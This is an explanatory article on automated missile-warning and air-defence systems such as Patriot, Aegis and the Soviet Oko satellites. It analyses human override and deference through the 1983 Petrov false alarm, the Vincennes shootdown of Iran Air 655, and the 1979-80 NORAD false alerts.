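# Automated warning and targeting systems in time-critical military decisions

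## How automated warning and targeting systems work

Armed forces use automated warning and targeting systems to detect approaching aircraft and missiles, identify them and decide whether to fire. These systems combine sensors, computers and, in many cases, weapons. An early-warning system uses satellites, radars and computers to report a possible missile attack before the missiles arrive. It has no weapons of its own, and its reports go to commanders and political leaders, who may have to decide on a nuclear response. An air-defence system also detects and identifies targets, but it can launch missiles at them. Examples include Patriot, a mobile land-based system that the U.S. Army has fielded since 1984, and Aegis, the radar and combat-control system on U.S. Navy cruisers. Computers do most of the detection and tracking, and people have minutes or seconds to accept or reject the result.

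Much of what outsiders know about these systems comes from incidents in which something went wrong. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with some 290 people aboard, over the Persian Gulf. The ship's radar data were accurate, but the crew believed that a hostile Iranian fighter was approaching. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 on 2 April (FlightGlobal, 2004). The software had classified the Tornado as a missile, and the F/A-18 was shot down after a false report of a missile.

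### From detection to launch

In the first step, detection, a satellite registers the heat of a rocket's exhaust or a radar registers the echo of its own pulse, which gives an object's position at one moment. People can choose where the sensor searches, but they have little to judge yet. The radar operators aboard *Vincennes* could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report and his superiors' comments on it.

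Computers then join successive detections into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed, height and label. An Aegis operator who selected a track saw its course, speed, altitude, range and bearing, along with any coded identification replies from the aircraft. The large screens in front of the captain showed the same tracks as symbols on a map but could not show altitude in real time. Operators could also type a label of up to 24 characters for a track, so anyone looking at the screen saw an operator's judgement next to the measured data.

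Classification means judging what kind of object a track is. Patriot's software does this from the object's flight profile and other characteristics, then puts a symbol on the operator's screen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. Aegis did not classify aircraft by type. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his comments on Fogarty's report that this remained a matter for human judgement. Aegis operators therefore had to make the classification themselves from numerical data, whereas Patriot operators could accept or question the one the software gave them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an engineering psychologist's account of more than 35 years with the system,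 reports that since 2003 the Army has taught Patriot trainees how to query the software's classifications.

Identification then sorts tracks into friendly, hostile and unknown. The evidence includes where an aircraft took off, whether it keeps to an airline route and timetable, whether it answers radio warnings, and what its own radar transmits. Patriot crews can leave the sorting to the software or do it by hand. Aboard the *Vincennes*, an operator entered Flight 655 as "unknown, assumed enemy" as soon as it was over water.

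Another piece of evidence is the reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio query sent by a ground station, ship or aircraft. A transponder on the receiving aircraft answers with a code. The codes come in numbered modes. Modes 1 and 2 are military, Mode 3 is common to military and civil aircraft, and Mode 4 is military and encrypted. A reply can also carry the aircraft's altitude.

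A U.S. Army manual, *FM 44-46*, describes a simple identification system for a gunner who aims a launcher by eye. Two beeps mean a positive friend, replying in Mode 4. One beep means a possible friend, replying in Mode 3. Many beeps mean an unknown aircraft, and no beep means a malfunction. No pattern means "enemy". An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, but it may also be a friend with a broken transponder or with codes the ground station does not have. A civil code also proves little. Fogarty rated Mode 3 the least reliable because any aircraft can transmit it. U.S. forces had observed Iranian military aircraft using Modes 1, 2 and 3 and sometimes following airline routes.

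Once the tracks have labels, the system or its crew can recommend what to do about them. According to the Army's manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), Patriot's programs work out which targets are hostile and threatening and in what order to engage them, then show the result to the operators. On *Vincennes*, an officer relayed the console operators' reports to the captain and recommended what to do.

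Authorisation is the decision to fire. It has to follow the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a unit may or must open fire, and the person who gives it may be far from the console. Each Patriot battery reports to a battalion control centre, and after the 2003 shootdowns the Air Force took over authority for any Patriot shot. Hawley found this arrangement still in place in 2017. The captain of *Vincennes* asked the task-force commander to concur before he fired. The commander agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first, but he had no usable live data link and could not check the report himself.

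The launch is the most mechanical part. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of another Army manual, describes the sequence. The control station's computer sends a launch command to the launcher by fibre-optic cable or radio. The radar picks up the outgoing missile, and the computer steers it towards the target until the missile's own seeker takes over. An operator can still abort the missile in flight. On *Vincennes*, the launch required separate actions by several people, including a supervisor, who pressed a button to authorise firing, and the captain, who turned a key.

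### Semi-automatic mode, automatic mode and supervisory control

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so hesitation may let a real missile through. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so hesitation sends an interceptor at whatever the software has labelled a target. A unit can stay in automatic mode without firing while its launchers are on standby, but it can fire automatically again as soon as a launcher returns to ready status.

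One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier American anti-ballistic-missile system from the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to counter the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are more likely to be misidentified. Early studies that Hawley worked on supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because its software was "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations.

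He does not want to abolish the mode, though, because the steps of a ballistic missile engagement are too complex and too fast for a person to carry out directly, and a mass attack could overwhelm a crew that controlled the system too tightly. He objects that the mode is close to all-or-none, so operators have few chances to influence an engagement once it is under way.

In automatic mode, the operator monitors the process and intervenes when needed but does not run each step, an arrangement called supervisory control. Engineers also describe this person as "on the loop", whereas people "in the loop" make all or most of the decisions. U.S. policy requires "positive human control" over such weapons, but Hawley complains that nobody has clearly defined the phrase. In his experience, officials consider the requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the console. Patriot operators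 have formal authority to override any automatic engagement, but they need time to do so and enough knowledge to see that something is wrong.

### False alarms, misses and base rates

A false alarm is a report of a threat that does not exist. A miss is a real threat that the system does not report, or that nobody acts on. Reducing one tends to increase the other. If programmers set the software to classify a wide range of flight profiles as missiles, it will catch unfamiliar missiles but also misidentify some aircraft. If they narrow the range, it will misidentify fewer aircraft but may miss an unusual missile. Better sensors can reduce both errors, but with the sensors a crew has, someone must choose the balance between them. In a system like Patriot, the programmers make much of that choice before the crew operates it.

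The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on the base rate, the proportion of real threats among all the cases the system assesses. When real threats are rare, even a system that seldom errs can produce more false alarms than true ones, because it assesses far more harmless cases than real threats.

The base rate depends on which aircraft one counts, as the Persian Gulf in 1988 shows. In one week that July, at least 1,775 airline flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre alone, while the Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on shipping had been in February. But of the 150 radio challenges the U.S. task force issued in the month before the shootdown, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. An officer recalling those challenges would expect the next one to concern a military aircraft, even though a count of all air traffic would suggest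 an airliner.

### Five ways a decision can turn out

An override is a person's decision to act against the machine's report or recommendation. Deference is acting on the report or recommendation without an effective check. How either turns out depends on whether the machine was right, so the usual account has four outcomes:

- Right override: the machine is wrong and the person rejects its report, as Petrov did.
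- Wrong override: the machine is right and the person rejects its report, for instance by dismissing a real missile as a glitch.
- Right reliance: the machine is right and the person acts on it. This is what the designers intend, and it makes few headlines.
- Wrong deference: the machine is wrong and the person goes along with it, as the Patriot crew did when it fired at the Tornado.

Flight 655 does not fit any of them. Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft with a civil IFF code, but people in the control room reported a descending fighter. They misread correct data and acted on the misreading, so they neither knowingly overrode the system nor deferred to it. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if the ship's command and decision system had been his only source of tactical information.

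Training to distrust the machine might have helped the crew that fired at the Tornado, but it would not have helped the crew of *Vincennes*, who needed to recheck their readouts. Fogarty recommended, among other things, that the Navy consider showing altitude directly on the large screens.

All five labels describe results in hindsight, so they do not establish who was at fault. Fogarty found that the captain had acted prudently on the information he used, even though some of it was false.

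### How much time people have

The decision window is the time between a decision-maker learning of a possible threat and the last moment when acting would still help. For a nuclear missile warning, the window is only minutes, because an intercontinental missile flies for roughly half an hour and detection, checking and consultation take up much of that time. Crowe estimated that the captain of *Vincennes* had less than five minutes. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, put it at about four minutes, and Fogarty at about three minutes and 40 seconds. The Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had about one minute.

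Passing information from sensor to commander also takes up some of the time available for a decision. On *Vincennes*, seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire, and by Fogarty's count nearly half of that had gone before the captain knew of a possible threat. He was also fighting a gun battle with Iranian small boats. Crowe noted that a long-range radar normally gives a crew more time, but that much of this advantage disappears near a coastal airfield, where an aircraft is already close when it takes off. Crist, commenting on the inquiry, put the captain's actual decision window at less than a minute, as the aircraft came within ten miles of the ship.

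## How a satellite sensor raised a false alarm in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile at the Soviet Union, and then reported four more. The satellite system, called Oko (an old Russian word for "eye"), had been on combat duty since 1982. Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, was in charge of the control centre. He had perhaps eight to ten minutes to decide whether the alarm was real, somewhat longer than the captain of *Vincennes* had, but he had little except satellite data to go on. He correctly called the alarm false, but it is hard to say how good his grounds were, or what would have happened if he had confirmed it. Much of the evidence comes from interviews he gave more than fifteen years later, and his accounts are not always consistent.

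### What an Oko satellite could see

The Soviet Union already had ground radars around its borders, but they could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) estimate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that these radars could give at most 15 minutes' warning. A satellite that detected the launch could extend this to about 30 minutes, nearly the whole flight of an intercontinental missile.

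Each satellite carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across and an infrared sensor that detected the heat of a missile's exhaust, according to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*. The sensor could detect a burning motor against space but not against the Earth, so the designers placed the satellites where they would see the American missile fields almost edge-on, at the edge of the Earth. A missile's plume would become visible once it rose past that edge. This worked only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the missile at the end of its burn.

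A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above one point on the equator, and one at the longitude of the United States would have been out of sight of any control station on Soviet soil. The Oko satellites instead used elongated orbits, travelling from about 600 kilometres above the Earth to 39,700 and back twice a day. Each satellite was in the right position for about six hours out of 24, so the system needed at least four to watch the missile fields continuously. The full design called for nine, so that several would watch the same fields at once and sunlight, direct or reflected off clouds, would be less likely to blind them all together. According to Podvig's list of launches and failures, seven satellites were working on the night of the alarm.

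The satellites sent their pictures directly to Serpukhov-15, a secret control station about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow. A computer there searched the data for launches and worked out the type of missile, its path, and where and when it would land, as Petrov explained to the Danish journalist Libak (2004), in *Nuclear War*. The software ran each suspected launch through a series of tests before it raised an alarm. Petrov said there were 28 or 29 tests in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), while the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* gives the number as more than 30. The alarm then appeared with a reliability rating, which on 26 September was "highest".

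That rating was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the thirty tests were not independent of one another. They all seem to have used data from the satellites, so a misleading signal that was bright enough could pass one after another.

The satellites also carried several smaller telescopes, which most likely gave a wide view of the Earth in infrared and visible light. Operators on the ground used these pictures to supplement the main sensor. A real launch appeared on their monitors as a bright, funnel-shaped streak that grew longer and then vanished behind the curve of the Earth. Petrov had watched many American test launches this way.

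### How sunlight could pass for missile plumes

The satellite on watch was Cosmos 1382, launched in June 1982, and it was near the highest point of its orbit. Northern Europe was dark below it, but it was afternoon in Montana, where Malmstrom Air Force Base had Minuteman missiles in silos. According to a reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, the sun would have been directly behind Malmstrom, as seen from the satellite, when the alarm went off.

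Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches a distant sensor. Around the equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors and reflected much more of the light in one direction. The designers had counted on the satellite's edge-on view to dim unwanted sunlight, because light reflected from near the ground has to pass through a great deal of air, which absorbs infrared. High clouds lie above much of that air, so their reflections would have reached the sensor far less dimmed. As sunlight reflected off successive clouds, the software reported a series of launches.

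Forden and colleagues call the high clouds over Malmstrom a guess, but their explanation agrees with what Petrov and others told David Hoffman for *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (The Washington Post, 1999). They said the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds, and that programmers later rewrote the software that should have filtered it out. Podvig also blames software that could not handle reflections properly.

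In 1984 the Soviet Union began to keep a backup satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, which saw the missile fields from a different direction. Forden and colleagues take this as consistent with their account of the 1983 false alarm, since sunlight reflected from clouds would be unlikely to cause a false alarm from both directions at once. The satellite is weaker support than it seems, because the plan for it predated the incident. Podvig's later history shows that the Soviet Union had registered the orbital position in 1981 and had meant to start using it in 1982.

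### The night of 26 September

Petrov was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time refining Oko's software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He had helped to design and install the control centre, as TIME recounts in its obituary, and had written the instructions for its technicians. He took regular 12-hour shifts there to keep up with how the system behaved, though he told Libak that he was standing in for a friend that night.

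He sat on an upper level and looked down through thick glass at a room the size of a gymnasium. Two large electronic maps covered its back wall, one of the Soviet Union and one of the United States, with nine missile bases marked on the American map.

Just past midnight, a siren sounded. A red display in front of Petrov flashed a word that English accounts translate as "start" or "launch", and a light blinked at one of the bases on the map. He told Hoffman that he and his crew were in shock for about 15 seconds. The Sun Journal describes 80 technicians and 40 officers jumping to their feet and looking up at him, until he shouted into an intercom that they should sit down and get on with their work.

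Petrov told the BBC that the siren sounded again a minute after the first alarm, for a second missile. The system then reported a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". His other interviews also have the reports arriving one by one, though Libak's version puts less time between them. Shorter retellings, such as the one in the South China Morning Post, describe a single signal of a multiple launch. The sequence matters because Petrov did not know from the start that there would be five reports. In Libak's version, he thought after the first alarm that a single missile could not be a nuclear war, and for the next few minutes he could not have known how many more the system would report.

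Sources disagree about what Petrov's superiors already knew. The centre did not usually report a single launch directly to the General Staff, the top of the military command. This time, Petrov told Hoffman, the reports came so fast that an alert went there automatically, before he had judged whether they were genuine. Forden and colleagues consider this possible but not certain. An entry in *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on the GlobalSecurity reference site, says instead that the satellite data reached the early-warning system's command post, but that no false warning went to the authorities the system was meant to alert. Both accounts could be true if the General Staff saw the raw satellite reports but never received a formal attack warning.

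Petrov called the duty officer at the command post, about 100 kilometres away, on a direct line. "This is insane," he said, according to Libak. The officer answered that he could see it too, and told Petrov to take it easy and do his job. The operators looking for a visible trace of the missiles had found none. Petrov rang the command post again and reported a false alarm. He had eight to ten minutes to decide, according to Libak's article, and by Hoffman's account he decided less than five minutes after the alert began.

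In some accounts, Petrov told nobody about the alarm. The BBC's article opens with him deciding not to report the launches to his superiors, but later describes him telephoning army headquarters to report a malfunction. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, writes that he had orders to pass the warning up and did not. But in his own interviews, Petrov said he did report to his superiors, and told them the warning was wrong. He could hardly have kept the alarm to himself anyway, because the officer at the command post had the same data in front of him.

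It is less clear whether Petrov broke his orders. He told the BBC that the protocol tied the decision to the computer's readouts and gave support staff no say in it. He added that it set no limit on how long he could think, though everyone knew that each second counted. But Forden and colleagues describe the centre's task as validating satellite warnings before they went any further, which only makes sense if the officer can reject one. Petrov seems to have not strictly followed the rule about readouts while doing the job he was assigned. He told TIME in 2015 that he had only been doing his job.

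After the second call he could only wait. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had happened, and he knew that there had been no missiles.

### Petrov's reasons

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that it showed only five missiles. He told Hoffman that nobody who wanted a war would begin it with so few. He had heard many times that an American attack would be a massive attempt to overwhelm the Soviet Union in one blow, and the United States had about a thousand Minuteman missiles.

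The small number of reported missiles was a good argument against an all-out attack, but it was weak evidence that no missiles were coming. A technical accident, an unauthorised launch or a strike aimed solely at the leadership in Moscow might also involve only a few. Petrov also had to rely on the number early, while more reports could still come in. The small number was a stronger argument for waiting. Podvig notes that Oko had to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate, but did not have to detect isolated launches. Five missiles could do terrible damage but could not destroy the Soviet arsenal. So even if the alarm was true, the country would lose little of its power to respond by waiting for better evidence.

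If Forden and colleagues are right, luck also played a part, because the missile count depended on how many clouds happened to catch the sun. Fifty clouds in the right place would have produced an alarm just as false as the one produced by five, but Petrov would have lost his best argument for doubting it.

He also distrusted the system, which he described to Hoffman as "raw" and rushed into service. Its record partly supports him. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The designers had fitted an explosive charge that went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground, and these charges destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before they were dropped from the design in 1983. Software faults persisted after Oko entered service. But most of this history had little bearing on whether a particular alarm was false, because a dead satellite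 would miss a real launch rather than report a false one.

There were closer precedents elsewhere in the warning system. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* lists six between January 1978 and December 1982. In one, a radar station near Irkutsk was running a missile-attack simulator to prepare for a visit by a senior Communist Party official. In two others, radio noise from the sun disturbed the radars. Petrov told Libak that, as far as he knew, nothing like the 1983 alarm had happened before outside exercises, so he may not have had these cases in mind. Distrust of the system was a reason to look at other evidence, but it weakens every alarm equally, so an officer with nothing else to go on would dismiss a real attack just as readily as a false alarm.

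More surprisingly, Petrov told the BBC that he doubted the alert because it looked too good. The supposed missile had passed all the software's checks, and he was not sure this was possible under the circumstances. His doubt deserves some respect because he had worked on the software for years. The "funny feeling" in his gut that he described to Hoffman may have been partly expertise that he could not put into words under pressure. But an outsider cannot check this, and distrusting alerts that look too good would be a dangerous general rule, because alerts for a real attack should look good too.

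He also told Libak that, shortly before midnight, he had noticed the line between day and night running down the middle of the United States on his monitor, and that the sudden change of light might have upset the satellite's calculations. Midnight in Moscow is mid-afternoon in the central United States, so the line cannot have been there at that hour. He remembered the first launch as coming from a base on the east coast, where the United States had no intercontinental missiles. He was recalling these details more than twenty years after the event, and the errors do not discredit the rest of his account, but they are a reason not to rely on any one detail.

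The lack of confirmation from other sensors gave Petrov two reasons to doubt the alarm, and the much stronger one was that his operators could see no plume. The BBC calls them satellite radar operators, and Libak also writes of radar, but Podvig's description of the equipment suggests that they were watching pictures from the satellite's smaller telescopes. A real missile should have left a streak on those pictures within the few minutes Petrov had, and he knew what such a streak looked like. The evidence wasn't fully independent, since the pictures probably came from the same satellite looking in the same direction, and glare that imitated a plume might also have hidden a real one. Still, the operators had judged the images for themselves and disagreed with the computer. This was the strongest evidence Petrov had at the time that the launches were not real.

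Petrov's other reason was that the ground radars had detected nothing. Hoffman and RFE/RL both list this among his grounds, but it had no value as evidence when he decided. If a missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and the radars give at most 15 minutes' warning, they could not have detected one until about 15 minutes after launch. Petrov decided in less than five, when the radars would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were on their way. The lack of detections began to count as evidence only about ten minutes after his second call, and by the end of his 23-minute wait it was very strong evidence.

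The Soviet Union had built a second kind of sensor, over-the-horizon radar, that might have helped in time. These radars bounce signals off the upper atmosphere and can detect a launch on the far side of the world almost at once. Podvig writes that they never worked as well as their designers had hoped and played no significant part in the warning system.

Petrov told Hoffman that his decision was partly a guess, and in later interviews, including one quoted in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015), he said he had put the odds at 50-50. He may not have meant the figure exactly. The evidence for a false alarm was probably stronger than that, given how rare real attacks are and what his operators had told him. But if he did feel that unsure, he did not tell the command post. In every version of the second call, he reported a false alarm or a malfunction.

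Petrov also gave different accounts of how much had depended on him. In 2004 he told Libak that it was difficult to know whether others would have acted differently, since nobody else in the country had been in that position. That answer is safer to rely on than his 2013 account to the BBC, in which he said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders, and that the country was lucky to have had him on shift.

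### How close it came to war

In the popular version, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The BBC describes Soviet retaliation as almost certain if he had reported the alarm as real. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought that leaders told of an attack would decide to strike back if they had only a couple of minutes.

The politics of that autumn make this easier to believe. Soviet pilots had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. NATO was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had told the KGB in 1981, when he was its chairman, that its main objective was not to miss enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, published that speech with other documents confirming that in 1983 senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and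 the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike.

The Soviet leadership's fear of attack does not by itself mean that Petrov was close to causing a nuclear launch. He could not launch anything himself. His report had to pass through the command centres of the early-warning system, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff before it reached Andropov, and the officers there could question a report of five missiles as well as he could.

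The larger disagreement is about whether the Soviet Union practised launch-on-warning, which means firing missiles in response to a sensor report, before the enemy's missiles land. Many Western observers assumed that it did. The opposing view is that the Soviet Union had organised its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. A sensor warning could lead the General Staff to issue a preliminary command that readied the forces for retaliation, but they would not fire until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. In the 1980s the country was also preparing to launch while an attack was still in progress, but that option too depended on the first explosions. Podvig's history fits this view. He finds that early warning had a rather limited role in Soviet nuclear operations, chiefly because the system never covered every place from which an attack could come.

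Frightened people might have departed from the plan, and what happened at the highest levels of the Kremlin that night was still unknown when The Washington Post told the story in 1999. But the timing of the radars also counts against the popular version. Even if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the radars would have had their first chance to detect the missiles about 15 minutes after the supposed launches. They would have detected nothing, roughly 15 minutes before the first missile could land. For war to follow, the leadership would have had to fire before the radars could check, in response to five missiles that only a new satellite system had reported, or disbelieve its own radars afterwards.

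Petrov's decision was therefore probably not the only thing that prevented a nuclear war. But if he had confirmed the attack, the General Staff might well have moved nuclear forces to higher readiness during one of the tensest months of the Cold War, and American intelligence might have noticed and reacted. Nobody can say how that would have ended. His decision avoided that risk, and he made it without knowing which of the later checks would work.

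### What happened to Petrov afterwards

Petrov's superiors praised him at first. The morning after the alarm, a senior commander came to the centre and said he would recommend him for a medal. Their attitude changed after Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, ordered an investigation. The investigators asked Petrov why he had not written everything down during the alarm. He replied that he had been holding a phone in one hand and the intercom in the other, so he had no hand free to write.

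Petrov never received the medal. Hoffman wrote that he was neither punished nor rewarded, but Petrov told Libak and the BBC that he had been reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook, not for his judgement of the alarm. He believed that the investigators had wanted a scapegoat. Forden and colleagues relay his view that the investigators would rather blame human error than admit that the military had rushed flawed equipment into service.

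Petrov left the armed forces in 1984 to care for his wife, who had a brain tumour, and later worked for the institute that had developed Oko. He kept quiet about the alarm for ten years because he thought the system's failure was shameful for the Soviet army. The story reached the press after the Soviet Union collapsed, and he went on to receive several international awards, but when Libak found him in 2004 he was living on a small pension in Fryazino, a town near Moscow. In May 2007 he visited Delta-01, a former Minuteman missile site in South Dakota now run by the National Park Service. He died in Fryazino on 19 May 2017.

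## Checking a missile warning against independent evidence

Petrov had little to compare with his satellite's alarm except pictures that probably came from the same satellite. American officers in those years had more ways to check a warning, with four command posts, satellites and radars that detected different things, and a set procedure for comparing them. They also had false alarms. The U.S. government investigated the most serious ones, in November 1979 and June 1980, and later declassified many of the papers, so outsiders can follow the checks almost minute by minute.

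### Two kinds of sensor

American warning data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command headquartered inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, as Oko did, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alarms for the Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), calls the pairing of satellites and radars a "fundamental and critical design feature".

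Dual phenomenology is the military term for checking a warning with two sensors that rely on different physical effects. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An infrared satellite would not have made that mistake. Oko's satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles, which a radar would not have done because sunlight on clouds returns no echo. Detection by a second type of sensor multiplies the odds that an attack is real, provided the two sensors would not both be wrong for the same reason.

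The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes the rule as requiring two sources to confirm an incoming missile before the United States retaliates. It is safer to read it as a rule for the officers who assess the warning. According to the Congressional Research Service, only the president can order a nuclear launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. Its account includes no requirement that he wait for radar confirmation.

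Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack could use up half of a land-based missile's 30-minute flight, because the northern American radars, like their Soviet counterparts, gave about 15 minutes' warning. Some analysts estimate that, allowing for the other steps between detection and launch, the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review his options and decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half the time of a land-based one.

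Coastal radars could detect a submarine's missiles within minutes of launch, but those missiles might also be the first to land. Hart and Goldwater warned that the missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the full system might be available only briefly.

### From duty officers to the president

When data looked threatening or ambiguous, four command posts held a conference call to compare their information: NORAD; the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and its alternate in Maryland. This first call, a missile display conference, ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat.

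If the commander of NORAD thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had convened one by the time Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in October 1980.

In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 conferences to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 and 69. Duty officers were therefore considering a possible attack about twice a week. The senators listed only four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, adds a fifth, on 6 June 1980. That looks like a mistake, because the White House memo *Another False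 Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, records that the alarm did not reach that level.

An officer joining one of these calls knew that every earlier one had ended without an attack. This was a good reason to doubt a new warning, but it could also make people careless. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said he was disturbed by "complacency" about false alerts.

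Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the Pacific coast mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands in March 1980 included a missile whose possible paths covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

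William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the October call at four in the morning. The radar indicated "with high confidence" that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) describes wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Technically, the duty officer should have brought Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call, but he held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

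A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with the same high confidence. It had detected a real object, but the object was space debris falling out of orbit. The confidence rating was a poor guide to whether an object was a missile, as was the "highest" reliability that Oko reported on the night of Petrov's alarm.

### November 1979: exercise data on live screens

The other two conferences began with data that did not come from a sensor. On 9 November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's warning display, and the system automatically sent it to the other command posts. More than 200 submarine-launched missiles seemed to be on their way. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo, which survives with two covering notes in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

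NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the attack was simulated. But some sensors also sent their data directly to the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, where officers noticed discrepancies within 60 seconds. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. The officers knew that both systems were working, which mattered because a blank display from a broken sensor would not have been evidence either way. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

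The cause of the false alarm is less certain than popular accounts suggest. Those accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, say a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. Hartinger (1980), a letter from NORAD's commander, reports that months of testing failed to reproduce the exact fault, and leaves open whether a person, a computer or both were to blame.

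Accounts also differ on how the forces responded. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency airborne command post took off without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force, but the Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft. Brown's version is probably more reliable because he wrote it in a secret memo within two weeks of the event, although he wanted to reassure the president.

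The best-known story about this alarm comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary and had heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

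The National Security Archive dates these calls to 9 November. The hour and the numbers would also fit the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began at 2.26 a.m. and showed 2,020 missiles on one display, so Gates or Brzezinski may have confused the two alarms. On either date, duty officers had strong reasons for doubt very early, but Brzezinski, the president's adviser, did not learn of them for several minutes.

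### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared them began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains that the false missiles never appeared on NORAD's own screens because the data for those screens took another route.

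The first burst, on 28 May, put 2,020 missiles on the Strategic Air Command's display for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. On 3 June the same display showed two missiles from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. The command's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. Even so, in less than two minutes the duty controller sent crews to their aircraft and had them start their engines. His instructions at the time required him to do this at any indication of an attack, because bombers needed every minute to escape.

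The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. Six minutes after the first false report, the screen again showed missiles, now 2,020 intercontinental ones. Six minutes later the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had all supposedly landed.

In June, duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real launch, and the command posts were receiving different figures. Either comparing the posts' displays with each other or checking them against the sensors was enough to expose the error. In November, the same simulated attack had appeared at several posts at once, so comparing their displays would not have exposed it, but checking them against the sensors did.

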